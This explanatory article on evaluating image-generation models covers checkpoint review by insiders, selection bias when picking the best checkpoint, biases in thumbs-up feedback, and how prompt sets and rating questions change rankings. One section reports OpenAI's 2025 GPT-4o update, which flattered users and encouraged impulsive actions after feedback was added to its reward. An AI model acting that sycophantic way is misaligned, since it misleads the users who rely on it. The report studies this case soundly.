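The leads of Google's Nano Banana were unusually frank about this in a November 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital. Besides the trials by artists and executives, Nicole Brichtova, the product lead, described formal human evaluation and "eyeballing" of results by different people. A Google team builds tools and good practices for the formal evaluation. She argued for eyeballing because a benchmark might show that a model is 10% better without showing that people can now restore a damaged family photo.

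People will accept a slightly wrong likeness of a stranger because they don't know what the right face looks like. During development, Brichtova uploaded a photo of herself and asked the model to put her on the red carpet. The result looked like her, which no earlier model had managed. Her colleagues were not very impressed, and saw what she meant only a couple of weeks later, after trying it with their own photos. The team therefore now has many of its members judge generated images of themselves. Hansa Srinivasan, the engineering lead, added that faces you know well also work, such as a colleague's.

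For this question, a few dozen people judging images of themselves are probably more useful than thousands of strangers. But a development team's faces don't represent the public's, so a model could do well on them and badly on children or the very old. Reviewers don't need to know which model made each image, since someone like Brichtova can judge a picture of herself without that label.

Krea also relies on insiders. The second and final stage of its preference tuning uses only human judgements, and Lee and colleagues report that the company collects them all in house, from people familiar with the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. These judgements train the model, whereas a grid review selects among models already trained, but insiders are useful for a similar reason. Someone who has seen ten thousand of a model's pictures knows that it often fuses fingers around cup handles and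 looks there first, while an outsider with eight seconds per image may never notice the fault.

No laboratory appears to have published a complete protocol for inspecting checkpoints, including how many people look, for how long, and what happens when they disagree. The nearest equivalents are for people choosing or using finished models. OpenAI's *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (2026) recommends writing down the criteria for each prompt in advance. Some criteria are pass-or-fail, so a picture of a mobile checkout screen fails if a required section is missing, however good it looks. Others, such as layout, are scored from 0 to 5. The guide's software stores each score with a reason, the image, and the settings that produced it, and can also store tags for the type of failure. The design company Kittl tested Krea 2 in June and July 2026 with a versioned set of 124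 prompts and scored each quality separately. Skin realism and lighting scored lowest, at 3.8 each, while text rendering scored 4.2. Both formats would suit a checkpoint grid with little change.

### How familiarity misleads

The knowledge that helps insiders find faults also makes them poor judges of whether a new checkpoint is an improvement. They know which column of images comes from the newest checkpoint, often because it is on the right. Some of them have spent weeks on the change being tested and want it to have worked.

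Developers also know the prompts. After months of looking at images from the same prompt, such as a fox in snow, the team will have adjusted the training data until the fox looks excellent. The grid of sample images is meant to guide these adjustments, but a good fox is then no longer much evidence that the model can generate a good badger. This can happen even if nobody trained on the test prompts, as long as the team kept whichever change improved their results each time.

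When reviewers record only a verdict, such as "column 7 feels better", nobody can later check the reasons or find out whether column 12 solved the same problem. It is also easier for one or two senior people to decide the outcome. If an executive praises column 7 aloud, others may be swayed to agree. A company may want its model to reflect one person's strong taste, and Black Forest Labs promotes FLUX.1 Krea [dev] as "opinionated". But the company should then know whose taste the model reflects, which is easier if all reviewers write down their verdicts before the discussion.

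The number of images is also a problem. A grid of 100 prompts and 10 checkpoints, with four seeds for each combination, contains 4,000 images, which take more than five and a half hours to view at five seconds each. Krea's system could save a checkpoint in roughly 30 seconds, so producing candidates is much quicker than examining them. A tired reviewer who works from top to bottom will give the last rows the least attention, and if those rows test lettering, faults in lettering will get through. The accounts from Google, Krea and Playground contain no measurements of how quickly attention fades, so the size of this effect is unknown. Giving each reviewer the rows in a different order at least keeps the same prompts from always getting the least attention.

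Enthusiasm inside a company can be a poor guide to what users will get. Photoroom released the third version of its own model in March 2024, after one person in the internal tests had compared the improvement to putting on glasses. The team later discovered a discrepancy between its internal results and what users were seeing, and admitted that it had taken too long to notice. Reviewer bias was not necessarily the cause, since parts of the app still suited the previous model, which no image grid would have revealed.

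### The best of twenty

Even attentive reviewers with no stake in the result will overrate the checkpoint they choose, simply because they chose it from many. Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints, all exactly as good as the baseline model they are meant to replace, and each gets 100 side-by-side comparisons with that baseline. Every checkpoint has a true win rate of 50%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

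$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. About two thirds of the checkpoints will therefore score between 45% and 55%. The team isn't interested in a typical checkpoint, however. It wants the best one, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle:

$$50\% + 1.87 \times 5\% \approx 59\%$$

Suppose a team compares 20 checkpoints with a baseline, collecting 100 votes for each, and none is actually better than the baseline. The highest-scoring checkpoint will still win about 59% of its votes on average, so the team picks it and believes it has gained more than 60 Elo points. On fresh prompts with fresh votes, its win rate falls back to about 50%. For a single checkpoint, a score of 60% or more would be quite strong evidence of improvement, since luck alone produces it less than 3% of the time. With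 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one scores that high by luck is about 44%.

In practice, some checkpoints really are better than others. Suppose their true win rates are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest scorer will then average about 61% in the test, while its true win rate averages about 53%. Choosing it is still worthwhile, because it beats the typical checkpoint by 3 points, but the apparent gain is nearly four times the real one. The team will also usually have passed over a better checkpoint, since the best of the 20 has a true win rate of about 56%.

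The calculation treats the 20 results as independent, which often somewhat overstates the effect of luck. If all the checkpoints are compared with the same baseline images, an unusually good baseline image lowers all their scores and doesn't help to separate them. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. If the chance errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would score about 57% instead of 59%.

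*Look Closer* (2026) gives a small real example, though it concerns programs that detect AI-generated images. Checkpoint 43, chosen by its average result on one collection of images, scored 68.03 on a second collection called Chameleon. Checkpoint 16, chosen by its Chameleon results, scored 71.29 there. A developer who reported only the second figure would be using the same images to choose the checkpoint and to grade it. The paper cautions that the difference of about 3 points may partly reflect a real difference between the two checkpoints, and a single test can't separate that from the effect of choosing and grading on the same images.

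An informal grid review has the same problem, but without percentages that would make it visible. Reviewers are drawn to the column in which the pictures happened to come out well. Selection can also happen within a single cell. For its user study, *ViCo* generated eight images with each method and showed people only the most attractive and best-aligned one. Every method got the same treatment, so the comparison may be fair, but it measures the best of eight attempts, and a user who generates one image will usually get something worse.

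### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to blind the reviewers, by removing the labels and shuffling the columns separately in each row. Each reviewer then picks a favourite in every row, and software counts the picks for each checkpoint. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) used a similar layout, in which annotators chose the best image in each of 72 rows. Each row showed ten stages of generating one picture, with a constant seed.

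Shuffling the images takes almost no time, but reviewers can then no longer read down a column, which is how they notice a checkpoint's recurring style. Teams can inspect twice instead, using a labelled grid to look for faults and then a shuffled one to make the choice. The blinding will be imperfect, since a reviewer who knows the waxy skin typical of the old model will recognise it without a label. Including the baseline twice, with different seeds, also helps. If reviewers clearly prefer one set of baseline images, the team learns how large a difference chance can produce.

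A team that chooses checkpoints using familiar prompts also needs a second list that nobody looks at until the choice is made. Real requests are a good source, and Li, Kamko and colleagues took the 1,000 prompts for their main user study from what people had typed into their product. Once the team has seen the results and started to fix the failures, the second list has become familiar too, so somebody has to keep collecting new prompts.

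Because the winner's score is inflated, the team needs a confirming study that compares the chosen checkpoint with the baseline again, using new prompts and new votes. The team must exclude the votes it used to make the choice, or luck will still inflate the result. If the true win rate is 55%, the study needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rate is 52%, it needs about 4,900. At 15 seconds per comparison, that is a little over three hours of work for the smaller study and about 20 hours for the larger one.

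Paid members of the public can judge images very quickly. *On-Demand Human Preference Data for AI Training* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2024) reports that Rapidata, a company that sells such judgements, gathered more than 2 million responses in a few days. Insiders are scarcer, and although five of them could finish the smaller study in 40 minutes each, the larger one would take each of them four hours, and they would be tired by the end. Krea's training had at least five stages, so a large confirming study after each one would delay the model noticeably. It makes more sense to accept some bad luck in the intermediate choices, where a mistake may only require some extra training, and to confirm the checkpoint the company intends to release.

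A company can check its choice of checkpoint by testing it under a code name on a public arena, as Google did with Nano Banana, because the votes are blind and the prompts are new. This works only if the company has already made its choice. If it enters 20 variants and releases the one with the highest score, the same votes are used to choose the model and to evaluate it, so they don't independently confirm the choice.

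## What do thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks measure?

After a release, users make far more pictures than any team could inspect, and many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each one. The clicks are easy to collect and come from people with real tasks, but they are hard to interpret because most users never click, and those who do may be reacting to something other than the picture.

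### What image products collect

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose. In Captivate, Adobe's software for making online courses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appear when the user hovers over a generated image. According to Adobe's *Provide feedback to improve image generation*, the user then picks from a list of issues, such as quality, relevance or incorrect elements, and can add a comment. Adobe receives this feedback with the details of the prompt and says it uses the feedback to improve future results.

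Firefly, Adobe's main image generator, also takes feedback on single images. Adobe said in November 2026 that it was still considering feedback on a whole set. For business customers, Adobe (2025) says it stores each rated or reported image with a pseudonymous user ID. It normally keeps feedback for six months and the ordinary log of generations for 90 days. Adobe doesn't train Firefly's main models on these customers' content, except in feedback programmes where the customer controls that use. A thumbs-down from a business account may therefore help Adobe fix a problem without becoming training data. Individual customers got a separate rating page, and *Rate Firefly Images*, by the Adobe community manager CMass (2023), presented it as a way to help train the model.

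Midjourney asks its subscribers to do work closer to a hired rater's. According to Midjourney's *Complete Tasks*, users pick their favourites from a grid to build a profile of their own taste, and vote for images to appear in a public gallery. Before a new version comes out, they may also choose between pairs of images to help calibrate it. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reported that the first test version of personalization needed at least 200 ratings or likes. Without personalization, Midjourney filled in whatever the prompt left open according to the combined preferences of its community.

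Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party* asked people to choose the more beautiful of two images by their own taste, or skip the pair. The prompts were picked at random from the community, so raters had usually not written them. Midjourney also warned that the images did not represent the model it was about to release. The ratings could help tune V8's personalization, but they did not measure how good the finished V8 would be.

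Rewards for rating images can attract bots and abuse. Midjourney gives an hour of fast computing time to each day's top 2,000 raters. It suspended an earlier scheme because of automation and abuse, which it estimated at perhaps as much as 50% (*Halting free-gpu rewards*), and later brought the free hours back with new bot detection. Random votes from scripts pull every result towards an even split, as meaningless prompts do on Arena.

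Implicit feedback is whatever the user does next. It covers many more people than the buttons do, but most actions have at least two plausible explanations:

| What the user does | Obvious explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the image | They want to use it | They want to repair it in another program |
| Enlarges it | It deserves a bigger version | A detail looks wrong and they want to check |
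| Edits it | It is nearly right | It has a fault |
| Generates again | The first result was bad | They liked it and want variations |
| Leaves | They gave up | They got what they needed at once |

In the business version of Firefly, opening a picture from the Favorites tab starts a new generation with the same prompt and settings. Counting every repeat generation as a failure would therefore misclassify some that users started because they liked the picture.

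Explicit and implicit signals can also conflict. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a tool that writes comments on research papers and lets users vote on each comment and mark it as resolved. Users resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down and only 24% of those they had voted up, perhaps because they were just clearing the disliked comments off the screen. A developer who took "resolved" to mean "useful" would have concluded that the disliked comments were better.

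### A click has no second picture

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down judge an image only against their own expectations, whereas in a side-by-side comparison they have another image to judge it against. Expectations vary between users and change over time. Someone who has just left a worse product may be delighted by a portrait that a long-standing subscriber would vote down. The same model may also get more thumbs-down as subscribers get used to good portraits.

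Two buttons also can't record how good or bad an image is. In *Suggestion re thumbs-up/thumbs-down image rating* (2023), a post on Adobe's forum, an early tester described requesting an image of a hand with all its fingers extended. Every result was malformed, but one had seven fingers, and the tester wanted a scale of one to four stars to rate it lower than the others. In a side-by-side vote, the tester could easily have marked that hand as worse.

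A user may click thumbs-down for reasons other than the picture's looks, such as a two-minute wait, the refusal of a harmless request, a misspelled name on a beautiful poster, or the price. In *Training Adobe's AI Model (Firefly)*, raya.ea.white (2026) complained that Adobe deducted paid credits for poor images, and sometimes for no image, even after a thumbs-down. A list of issues like Captivate's helps to separate these complaints if the user fills it in and the list includes the right complaint.

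### Who clicks, and who stays silent

The available response rates come from text products and are low. In Cider Chat, a coding assistant, users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Users of the paper-reviewing tool upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%.

A low rate would matter little if the people who clicked were a random sample. Usually they are not, because a spoiled picture is a stronger reason to click than an adequate one. Let *s* be the share of satisfied users, *u* the share of satisfied users who click thumbs-up, and *d* the share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down. If nobody presses the wrong button, then

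$$\text{share of thumbs up} = \frac{s\,u}{s\,u + (1-s)\,d}$$

For example, an old model might satisfy 80% of its users, with *u* at 1% and *d* at 5%. Out of 10,000 users, 8,000 are satisfied and 80 of them click thumbs-up, while 2,000 are dissatisfied and 100 click thumbs-down. Only 44% of the clicks are positive, although 80% of the users are satisfied.

Now suppose the company replaces it with a model that satisfies 75%, and that *u* rises to 2% while *d* stays at 5%. Out of 10,000 users, the 7,500 who are satisfied give 150 thumbs-up and the 2,500 who are dissatisfied give 125 thumbs-down, so 55% of clicks are positive. The dashboard shows a clear improvement, even though 500 more users are dissatisfied than before.

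A minor page redesign could double *u*. In *not allowed to comment on images*, Go_Vango8061 (2026) complained about being unable to give Firefly a thumbs-down, and another user replied that the buttons appear in the lower left corner when you hover over an image. Moving them into plain view would probably add clicks from many mildly pleased people who would never have searched for them. A new model that is duller on average but occasionally spectacular could also double *u*.

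More clicks would not solve the problem. The company sees only that 80 users in 10,000 clicked thumbs-up and 100 clicked thumbs-down. A model that satisfied just half its users would produce the same counts if 1.6% of the satisfied users and 2% of the dissatisfied users clicked. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) states the problem formally. Each topic has two observed numbers and three unknowns, so the clicks alone cannot determine the share of users who are satisfied.

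An outside estimate of how much likelier dissatisfied users are to click would fill the gap, because the formula rearranges to

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} \times \frac{d}{u}$$

Morandi and Viswanathan consider a ratio *d*/*u* between 1.5 and 6 typical. With 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, the satisfied share would then be between 55% and 83%.

They tested a more elaborate correction on about 10,000 text answers, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which users would respond. About 62% of the answers were good, but the estimate from raw clicks was 26%. The corrected estimate was 55%, with a range from 38% to 72%. The correction relied on rough prior knowledge of *u* and of *d*/*u*, which they say a company can get from its own feedback channel. That seems too optimistic, because the channel shows how many people clicked each button but not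 how many satisfied people didn't click. A short survey of randomly chosen users would be a better source, though some of them would ignore it too.

Thumbs-up clicks sometimes outnumber thumbs-down clicks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used feedback on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that was 75.7% positive in October 2024 and 73.4% positive in November. The paper warns against comparing such rates with general traffic because the users who click are self-selected, but it treats trends within the data as informative. Even a trend can mislead if click rates change. The same drop would have occurred if satisfied users had become 11% less likely to click and nothing else had changed.

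### What changes after a launch

Comparing clicks before and after a company switches models can mislead, because a launch also changes who uses the product and what they ask for. Suppose that before the launch, 80% of clicks are on portraits and 20% are on posters with lettering. If 80% of the portrait clicks and 50% of the poster clicks are positive, the overall positive share is 74%. The new model raises the positive share by three points for both kinds of image, but publicity about its lettering attracts so many poster-makers that posters now account for half the clicks. The overall positive share falls to 68%.

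The share of positive clicks differs a lot between kinds of request. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict user reactions to Meta's chat characters, which can also send pictures. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation that a model could predict the reaction from the type of request without assessing the quality of the reply.

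Existing users also change what they ask for. They may start requesting menus and book covers once they find that the new model can spell, or stop requesting horses after it draws several with five legs. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes the prompts a released model receives as the joint product of the model and its users. A fixed prompt set lacks this feedback, so testing with one can in principle rank the same models differently than user clicks do.

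The usual remedy for drift is a randomised experiment, or A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the old one over the same period. Nie and colleagues typically assigned 10% of traffic to each group and measured the results over a week. Because users are assigned at random and both groups see the same publicity and buttons, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the model.

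In Meta's tests, letting the characters make pictures on request raised "engagement breadth", the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active, by 1.7% over text alone. This is good evidence that people enjoyed having pictures in a chat, but it doesn't show whether the pictures were good. Clicks and revenue have the same limitation, since a garish picture might well beat a tasteful one on both. *Creative4U* (2025) reports month-long tests on the shopping site Taobao of a system that selects images for advertisements. In one comparison with an existing selection method, its choices raised the click rate by 2.4% and revenue per thousand views by about 2.1%.

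Randomisation doesn't remove the response bias either. It makes the two groups similar at the start, but the model can still change how many people click. If the model that satisfies 75% of users has a livelier style that doubles *u*, it will beat the model that satisfies 80% on the share of positive clicks, even in a perfectly run A/B test.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are more useful when reported separately, as rates per user or per image shown. In the earlier example, thumbs-up rise from 80 to 150 per 10,000 users, while thumbs-down rise from 100 to 125. The increase in thumbs-down is at least a reason to look at the images. Detecting it reliably takes about 28,000 independent users in each group, which is a huge number for a study with hired raters but a small one for a popular app.

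Measures that leave out inactive users create a similar problem. Nie and colleagues' second main measure, "engagement depth", is the average activity among users who were active at all. If 50 enthusiasts each make ten pictures a week and 50 casual users each make two, the average is six. If a new model then drives away half of the casual users, the average among those who remain rises to 7.3, even though the total number of pictures has fallen.

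A week is also too short to learn whether people tire of a style. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicted how often users would give a chatbot's replies a "love" reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes seen in live tests. The model can therefore give reliable early warning of a drop in love reactions, but the paper cautions that long-term signals, such as whether users stay with the product, can be much harder to model.

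### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of misleading approval concerns a text model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward in training, alongside several other changes. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Offline tests looked good, and the few users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user signals, a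 decision it later called wrong.

The worst of this has no close equivalent in ordinary image generation, because a picture of a landscape can't agree with a user's opinions, but pictures can still flatter. A tool that slims the user's jaw and smooths their skin may earn an immediate thumbs-up for a portrait that the user's friends later find odd. OpenAI's account doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. The release decision is more directly relevant to image models. The clicks and the A/B test both measured immediate approval, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, whereas the testers had noticed something different. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over such qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

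In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all. His objection applies to rewarding a model for approval, and much less to using complaints to decide what to investigate.

### Finding failures

Clicks are most useful for finding failures. A company can learn from a few complaints that its model puts two moons in night skies, even if the users who complained do so more readily than most. To estimate how many users are satisfied, it would also need to know who didn't click.

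Suppose that one picture in 1,000 has a second moon, that 5% of the users who get such a picture click thumbs-down, and that users vote down 1% of all pictures. A million pictures will then include 1,000 with the fault, and 50 of those will be among the 10,000 that users voted down. A reviewer who goes through the voted-down pictures will see a second moon once in 200 pictures instead of once in 1,000. This fivefold gain is modest, but the reviewer will also see the other faults that annoyed users, and each picture comes with the prompt that produced it. After finding one extra moon, the reviewer could search those prompts for "moon" to find the others quickly.

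Krea used complaints in this way. Lee and colleagues collected difficult prompts from internal downvotes, bug reports and requests that people had rewritten by hand. They sorted these by type of failure to keep every known type represented, and mixed them with prompts resembling ordinary use. They also wrote prompts to trigger known problems and generated many variants. They then chose prompts from this pool that were "hard but not hopeless", on which some attempts turned out clearly better than others, because prompts on which every attempt fails are of little use for training. They used the chosen prompts to train the prompt expander rather than the image generator. Either can cause a downvoted picture, and improving how the prompt is rewritten is sometimes the easier fix.

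Someone still has to examine the complaints to find out what caused them. When the paper-reviewing tool's team read the comments that users had voted down, 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. Another 6% came from errors in extracting text from the uploaded file, which a better reviewing model would not have fixed. An image company can expect a similar mixture of complaints about bad hands, over-strict filters, slow servers and billing. It will hear much less about faults that users don't notice, such as a portrait tool giving everyone the same nose, because each user sees only their own pictures.

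## How far do the prompts and the question decide the winner?

Users of a finished product pick their own prompts and decide what to complain about, but in a controlled comparison the evaluator chooses the prompts and the question. A different choice can produce a different winner. Google's Imagen 3 study is a good example because the team asked three questions about the same six models and repeated each question on three prompt sets.

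### Three questions on one prompt set

*Imagen 3* gives these Elo ratings for the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench:

| Model | Overall preference | Prompt alignment | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 1,098 | 1,083 | 1,095 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1,047 | 1,047 | 1,072 |
| DALL·E 3 | 1,028 | 1,028 | 969 |
| Midjourney v6 | 1,027 | 1,019 | 1,101 |
| Imagen 2 | 941 | 950 | 943 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 860 | 873 | 821 |

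Raters saw the prompt when judging overall preference and alignment, but not when judging appeal. Midjourney v6 came fourth on overall preference and first on appeal, while Imagen 3 came first on overall preference and second on appeal. Raters judging appeal chose Midjourney over Imagen 3 only 51.6% of the time. DALL·E 3 was level with Midjourney on overall preference but 132 points behind it on appeal, and on DrawBench's prompts it came last of the six models on appeal.

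The ratings for overall preference and alignment are very similar. No model's two ratings differ by more than 15 points on this prompt set, or by more than 19 on the other two, whereas Midjourney's ratings for overall preference and appeal differ by 74. Raters who could see the prompt apparently voted mostly on whether the picture matched it, even though they were free to decide how much that mattered. The wording may also have influenced them, since the overall preference question included an instruction to imagine using a tool. Showing raters the prompt and asking only about appeal would separate the effect of seeing the prompt from the effect of the wording.

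The same pattern appeared in the team's December 2024 comparison of 11 models, where Midjourney v6 came eighth on overall preference and fifth on visual quality.

Some studies put two questions into one. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) told raters to choose the image that better satisfied the prompt "while preserving overall visual quality". *FOCUS* (2025), which is about prompts with several subjects, asked which image showed all of them correctly, and told raters to go by looks if both did equally well. The tie-break makes the instruction clearer, but the win rate still mixes two kinds of vote. If both images are correct for 70% of the prompts, most votes are about looks. A method that wins only 40% of the comparisons where correctness differs, and 65% of the others, gets

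$$0.3 \times 40\% + 0.7 \times 65\% = 57.5\%$$

and seems better at drawing the right subjects when it is actually worse. Asking raters to record whether they used the tie-break would expose this at almost no cost.

### The same question on other prompts

With the question fixed at overall preference, Imagen 3's lead still depends on the prompts:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Typical contents | Runner-up | Imagen 3's lead |
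|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 1,600 | Designers' requests, many with counting, comparison or negation | Stable Diffusion 3 | 51 points |
| DrawBench | 200 | Short tests of colour, number, position, lettering and odd combinations | Stable Diffusion 3 | 15 points |
| DALL·E 3 Eval | 170 | Common product uses, such as people, places, products and artwork | Midjourney v6 | 11 points |

On DALL·E 3 Eval, the top four models are within 21 points of each other. Imagen 3 nearly tied with Midjourney there, winning 50.5% of their comparisons, but it won 58.0% on GenAI-Bench.

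DALL·E 3's developers supplied its images for the two smaller sets, which might have helped DALL·E 3 but can't explain why Midjourney also caught up. More likely, Imagen 3 is good at prompts with numbers and several objects, which are common in GenAI-Bench, and the strong models are closer together on ordinary requests. Votes broken down by type of prompt would show whether this is right.

Midjourney v6 did better in a new public arena run by Artificial Analysis, where it led more than a dozen other models in 2024, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. Voters there also saw the prompt, so seeing it does not always count against Midjourney. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis still rated Midjourney v6 98 points above DALL·E 3, which predicts that Midjourney would win 64% of their matchups. The two models were level on GenAI-Bench. The voters differed as well as the prompts, so the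 prompts may not explain the whole gap.

The same caution applies to shifts in that leaderboard's rankings between June and September 2026, when both the prompts and the voters changed. An "agentic" version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3 fell from fifth to 48th. Only 13 of the 47 models above it in September had come out after June.

Prompts have a large effect on scores even when they don't affect the ranking. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) ran several generators on 50 prompts and scored the images with a model of human preference. The scores depended more on the prompt than on the generator. But a hard prompt lowers every generator's score, and a side-by-side comparison removes that shared effect, so the ranking changes only when a prompt is harder for one generator than for another.

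Any fixed list also leaves out most of what people might request. If one request in 1,000 is for an axolotl, a random sample of 170 requests has an 84% chance of containing none, and a sample of 1,600 has a 20% chance. Evaluators therefore write separate prompt sets for unusual subjects. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) used 20 prompts from one of these, RareBench, with 50 seeds each. Evaluators can use such a set to find a weakness, but not to estimate how many users would run into it.

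### Prompts too long to check

Google's raters could not properly check images against captions averaging 136 words, so they compared the images with the original photographs instead. On this test, Imagen 3 led by 114 points, its largest margin in the side-by-side tests, and won 63% of its comparisons with second-placed Midjourney. DALL·E 3 came fifth, although it was only one point behind Imagen 3 when alignment was tested on the DALL·E 3 Eval prompts.

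Comparing images with a photograph makes the raters' job manageable, but it also changes what they judge. Even a long caption omits a great deal. If it mentions a dog beside a fence, a generator may reasonably put the dog on the left when the photograph has it on the right, and a rater may count that as a mistake. Pictures that look like photographs may also have had an advantage, although the team told raters to ignore style. VQAScore, which uses the text and not the photograph, gave the same order except that it placed DALL·E 3 above Imagen 2. The photographs therefore probably don't explain Imagen 3's lead, but they may have moved DALL·E 3 down a place. The method also works only for prompts that began as descriptions of photographs, which excludes imaginary scenes such as a girl riding a purple dragon.

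*DetailMaster* (2025) takes another approach to long prompts by having a language model score each attribute separately. OpenAI's GPT Image-1 got about 98% on style and 99% on lighting, but only 40% on the details of people. A rater taking a quick look would see the right style and lighting and could easily miss a wrong detail, such as the buttons on a coat. Repeating the scoring changed the results by less than 0.5%, which shows that the language model is consistent but not that its scores are accurate.

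Arena has this problem too. Several of the visitor prompts Arena published as examples are well over 100 words long. One is for an album cover divided between spring and winter, with three people in specified poses and no text. A visitor who typed or pasted such a prompt knows roughly what it contains, but still has dozens of details to check in each image and can vote without checking any.

### Other languages

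Artificial Analysis writes all its prompts in English, and results from two recent benchmarks differ somewhat on whether the language of the prompts affects the ranking. *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (2026) compared 13 models and found that FLUX.2-dev led in English and Baidu's ERNIE-Image led in Chinese. Tongyi Lab's *Beyond Basic Generation*, which describes Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Bench, found the same five models at the top in both languages, with GPT Image 2 leading by about five points in each.

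The margins between models make these results easier to reconcile. In the 13-model comparison, FLUX.2-dev came first in 55.2% of 2,000 random redraws of the prompts, and ERNIE-Image in the other 44.8%. A change of language can easily reorder two models that close, but it would need a much larger effect to overturn a clear lead. Both benchmarks scored pictures automatically rather than by votes on appeal. English and Chinese are also two of the languages with the most training material, so neither benchmark provides much evidence about prompts in Bengali or Swahili.

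The language of the prompt can also differ from the language in the picture. One of Arena's examples is an English prompt for an illustration with an inspirational quotation in Spanish. A voter who can't read Spanish may not notice a missing accent or a nonsense word.

### Edits and professional briefs

None of Google's three prompt sets covers editing an existing picture, which has to be judged partly on what stayed the same. OpenAI's guide to image evaluation recommends checking whether the model made the requested change, kept it within the intended area, and left everything else intact. If a user asks for a red scarf and the model also smooths the face, raters who are asked only which result looks better may reward the mistake. Artificial Analysis has a separate editing benchmark that pairs each instruction with a source image and sorts the instructions into seven kinds, from cropping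 to changes that must preserve a person's identity.

Professional briefs add practical requirements, such as a product that must match the real one. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a blind test by Everypixel, which sells access to image generators. Thirteen production professionals made 863 comparisons among three models and real photographs, across 48 commercial scenes. GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs when all the comparisons were combined, but direct comparisons between the two showed no clear difference. These results can differ because the combined ranking also reflects how often each beat the two weaker models. If the comparisons were evenly spread, each pairing got about 144, which gives a standard error of four percentage points in the win rate.

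An earlier test, Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark*, had four professionals score 34 images. They gave the model an average of 9.8 out of 10 for following the prompt, but the crowd scene scored 6.9. Everypixel concluded that crowd scenes "fail reliably", which is a strong conclusion from one generation per use case. *GPT Image 2 in the AI Image Arena* (2026), from another vendor, BudgetPixel, lists the same model as ninth of 24 for prompt adherence and first for "glamour". A buyer could therefore cite a test to call the model either excellent or mediocre at following prompts.

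### What one picture per prompt cannot show

Most of these tests use one picture from each model for each prompt. Artificial Analysis does, and so did *FOCUS*, which fixed the seed at 0. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) note in *T-DIG* that products, by contrast, typically show four to eight images per prompt so that users can choose.

One picture per prompt is enough to estimate a model's average. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) warns that the random starting noise makes results vary, but much of this variation averages out over many prompts. *WISE* (2025) repeated its automatic evaluation with five seeds, and the models' ranks stayed stable. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) did the same for ten open models on prompts about cause and effect. On one group of prompts, FLUX.2-dev averaged 0.257 and Qwen-Image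 0.244, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.009 and 0.008. A test with one seed would reverse those two about one time in seven, but would rarely reverse models that were further apart.

In *Naïve PAINE*, starting noise that scored high on one prompt was hardly any better than other noise on the next, so a fixed seed such as 42 is unlikely to give consistently better images. *AtelierEval* (2026) points out that most commercial models do not let users set a seed. With those models, evaluators can only run the prompt again. IMG.LY's *Benchmark prompts* handles this simply, by running a concert-poster brief on three seeds for each model and taking repeated samples from models without a seed setting.

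A steady average can still hide very different behaviour on each prompt. For example, two models might each produce four pictures of a lighthouse in a storm, with every picture scored out of ten. Model A returns four nearly identical pictures that each score 7. Model B returns a night scene that scores 9, a watercolour and an aerial view that score 6 each, and a picture that scores 2 because the lighthouse melts into the rocks.

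| Test | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random picture from each | Wins 75% | Wins 25% | A |
| Best of four | 7 | 9 | B |
| Whole grid: which gives more choice? | One idea | Three usable ideas | B |
| Whole grid: which would you publish unchecked? | No failures | One failure | A |

Model B is better for a designer looking for ideas, who can ignore failures like the melted lighthouse. Model A is better for a shop that generates 1,000 product pictures overnight without checking them, because at B's failure rate about 250 would be ruined. The usual side-by-side test is more useful to the shop than to the designer, although designers are more likely to read the leaderboard.

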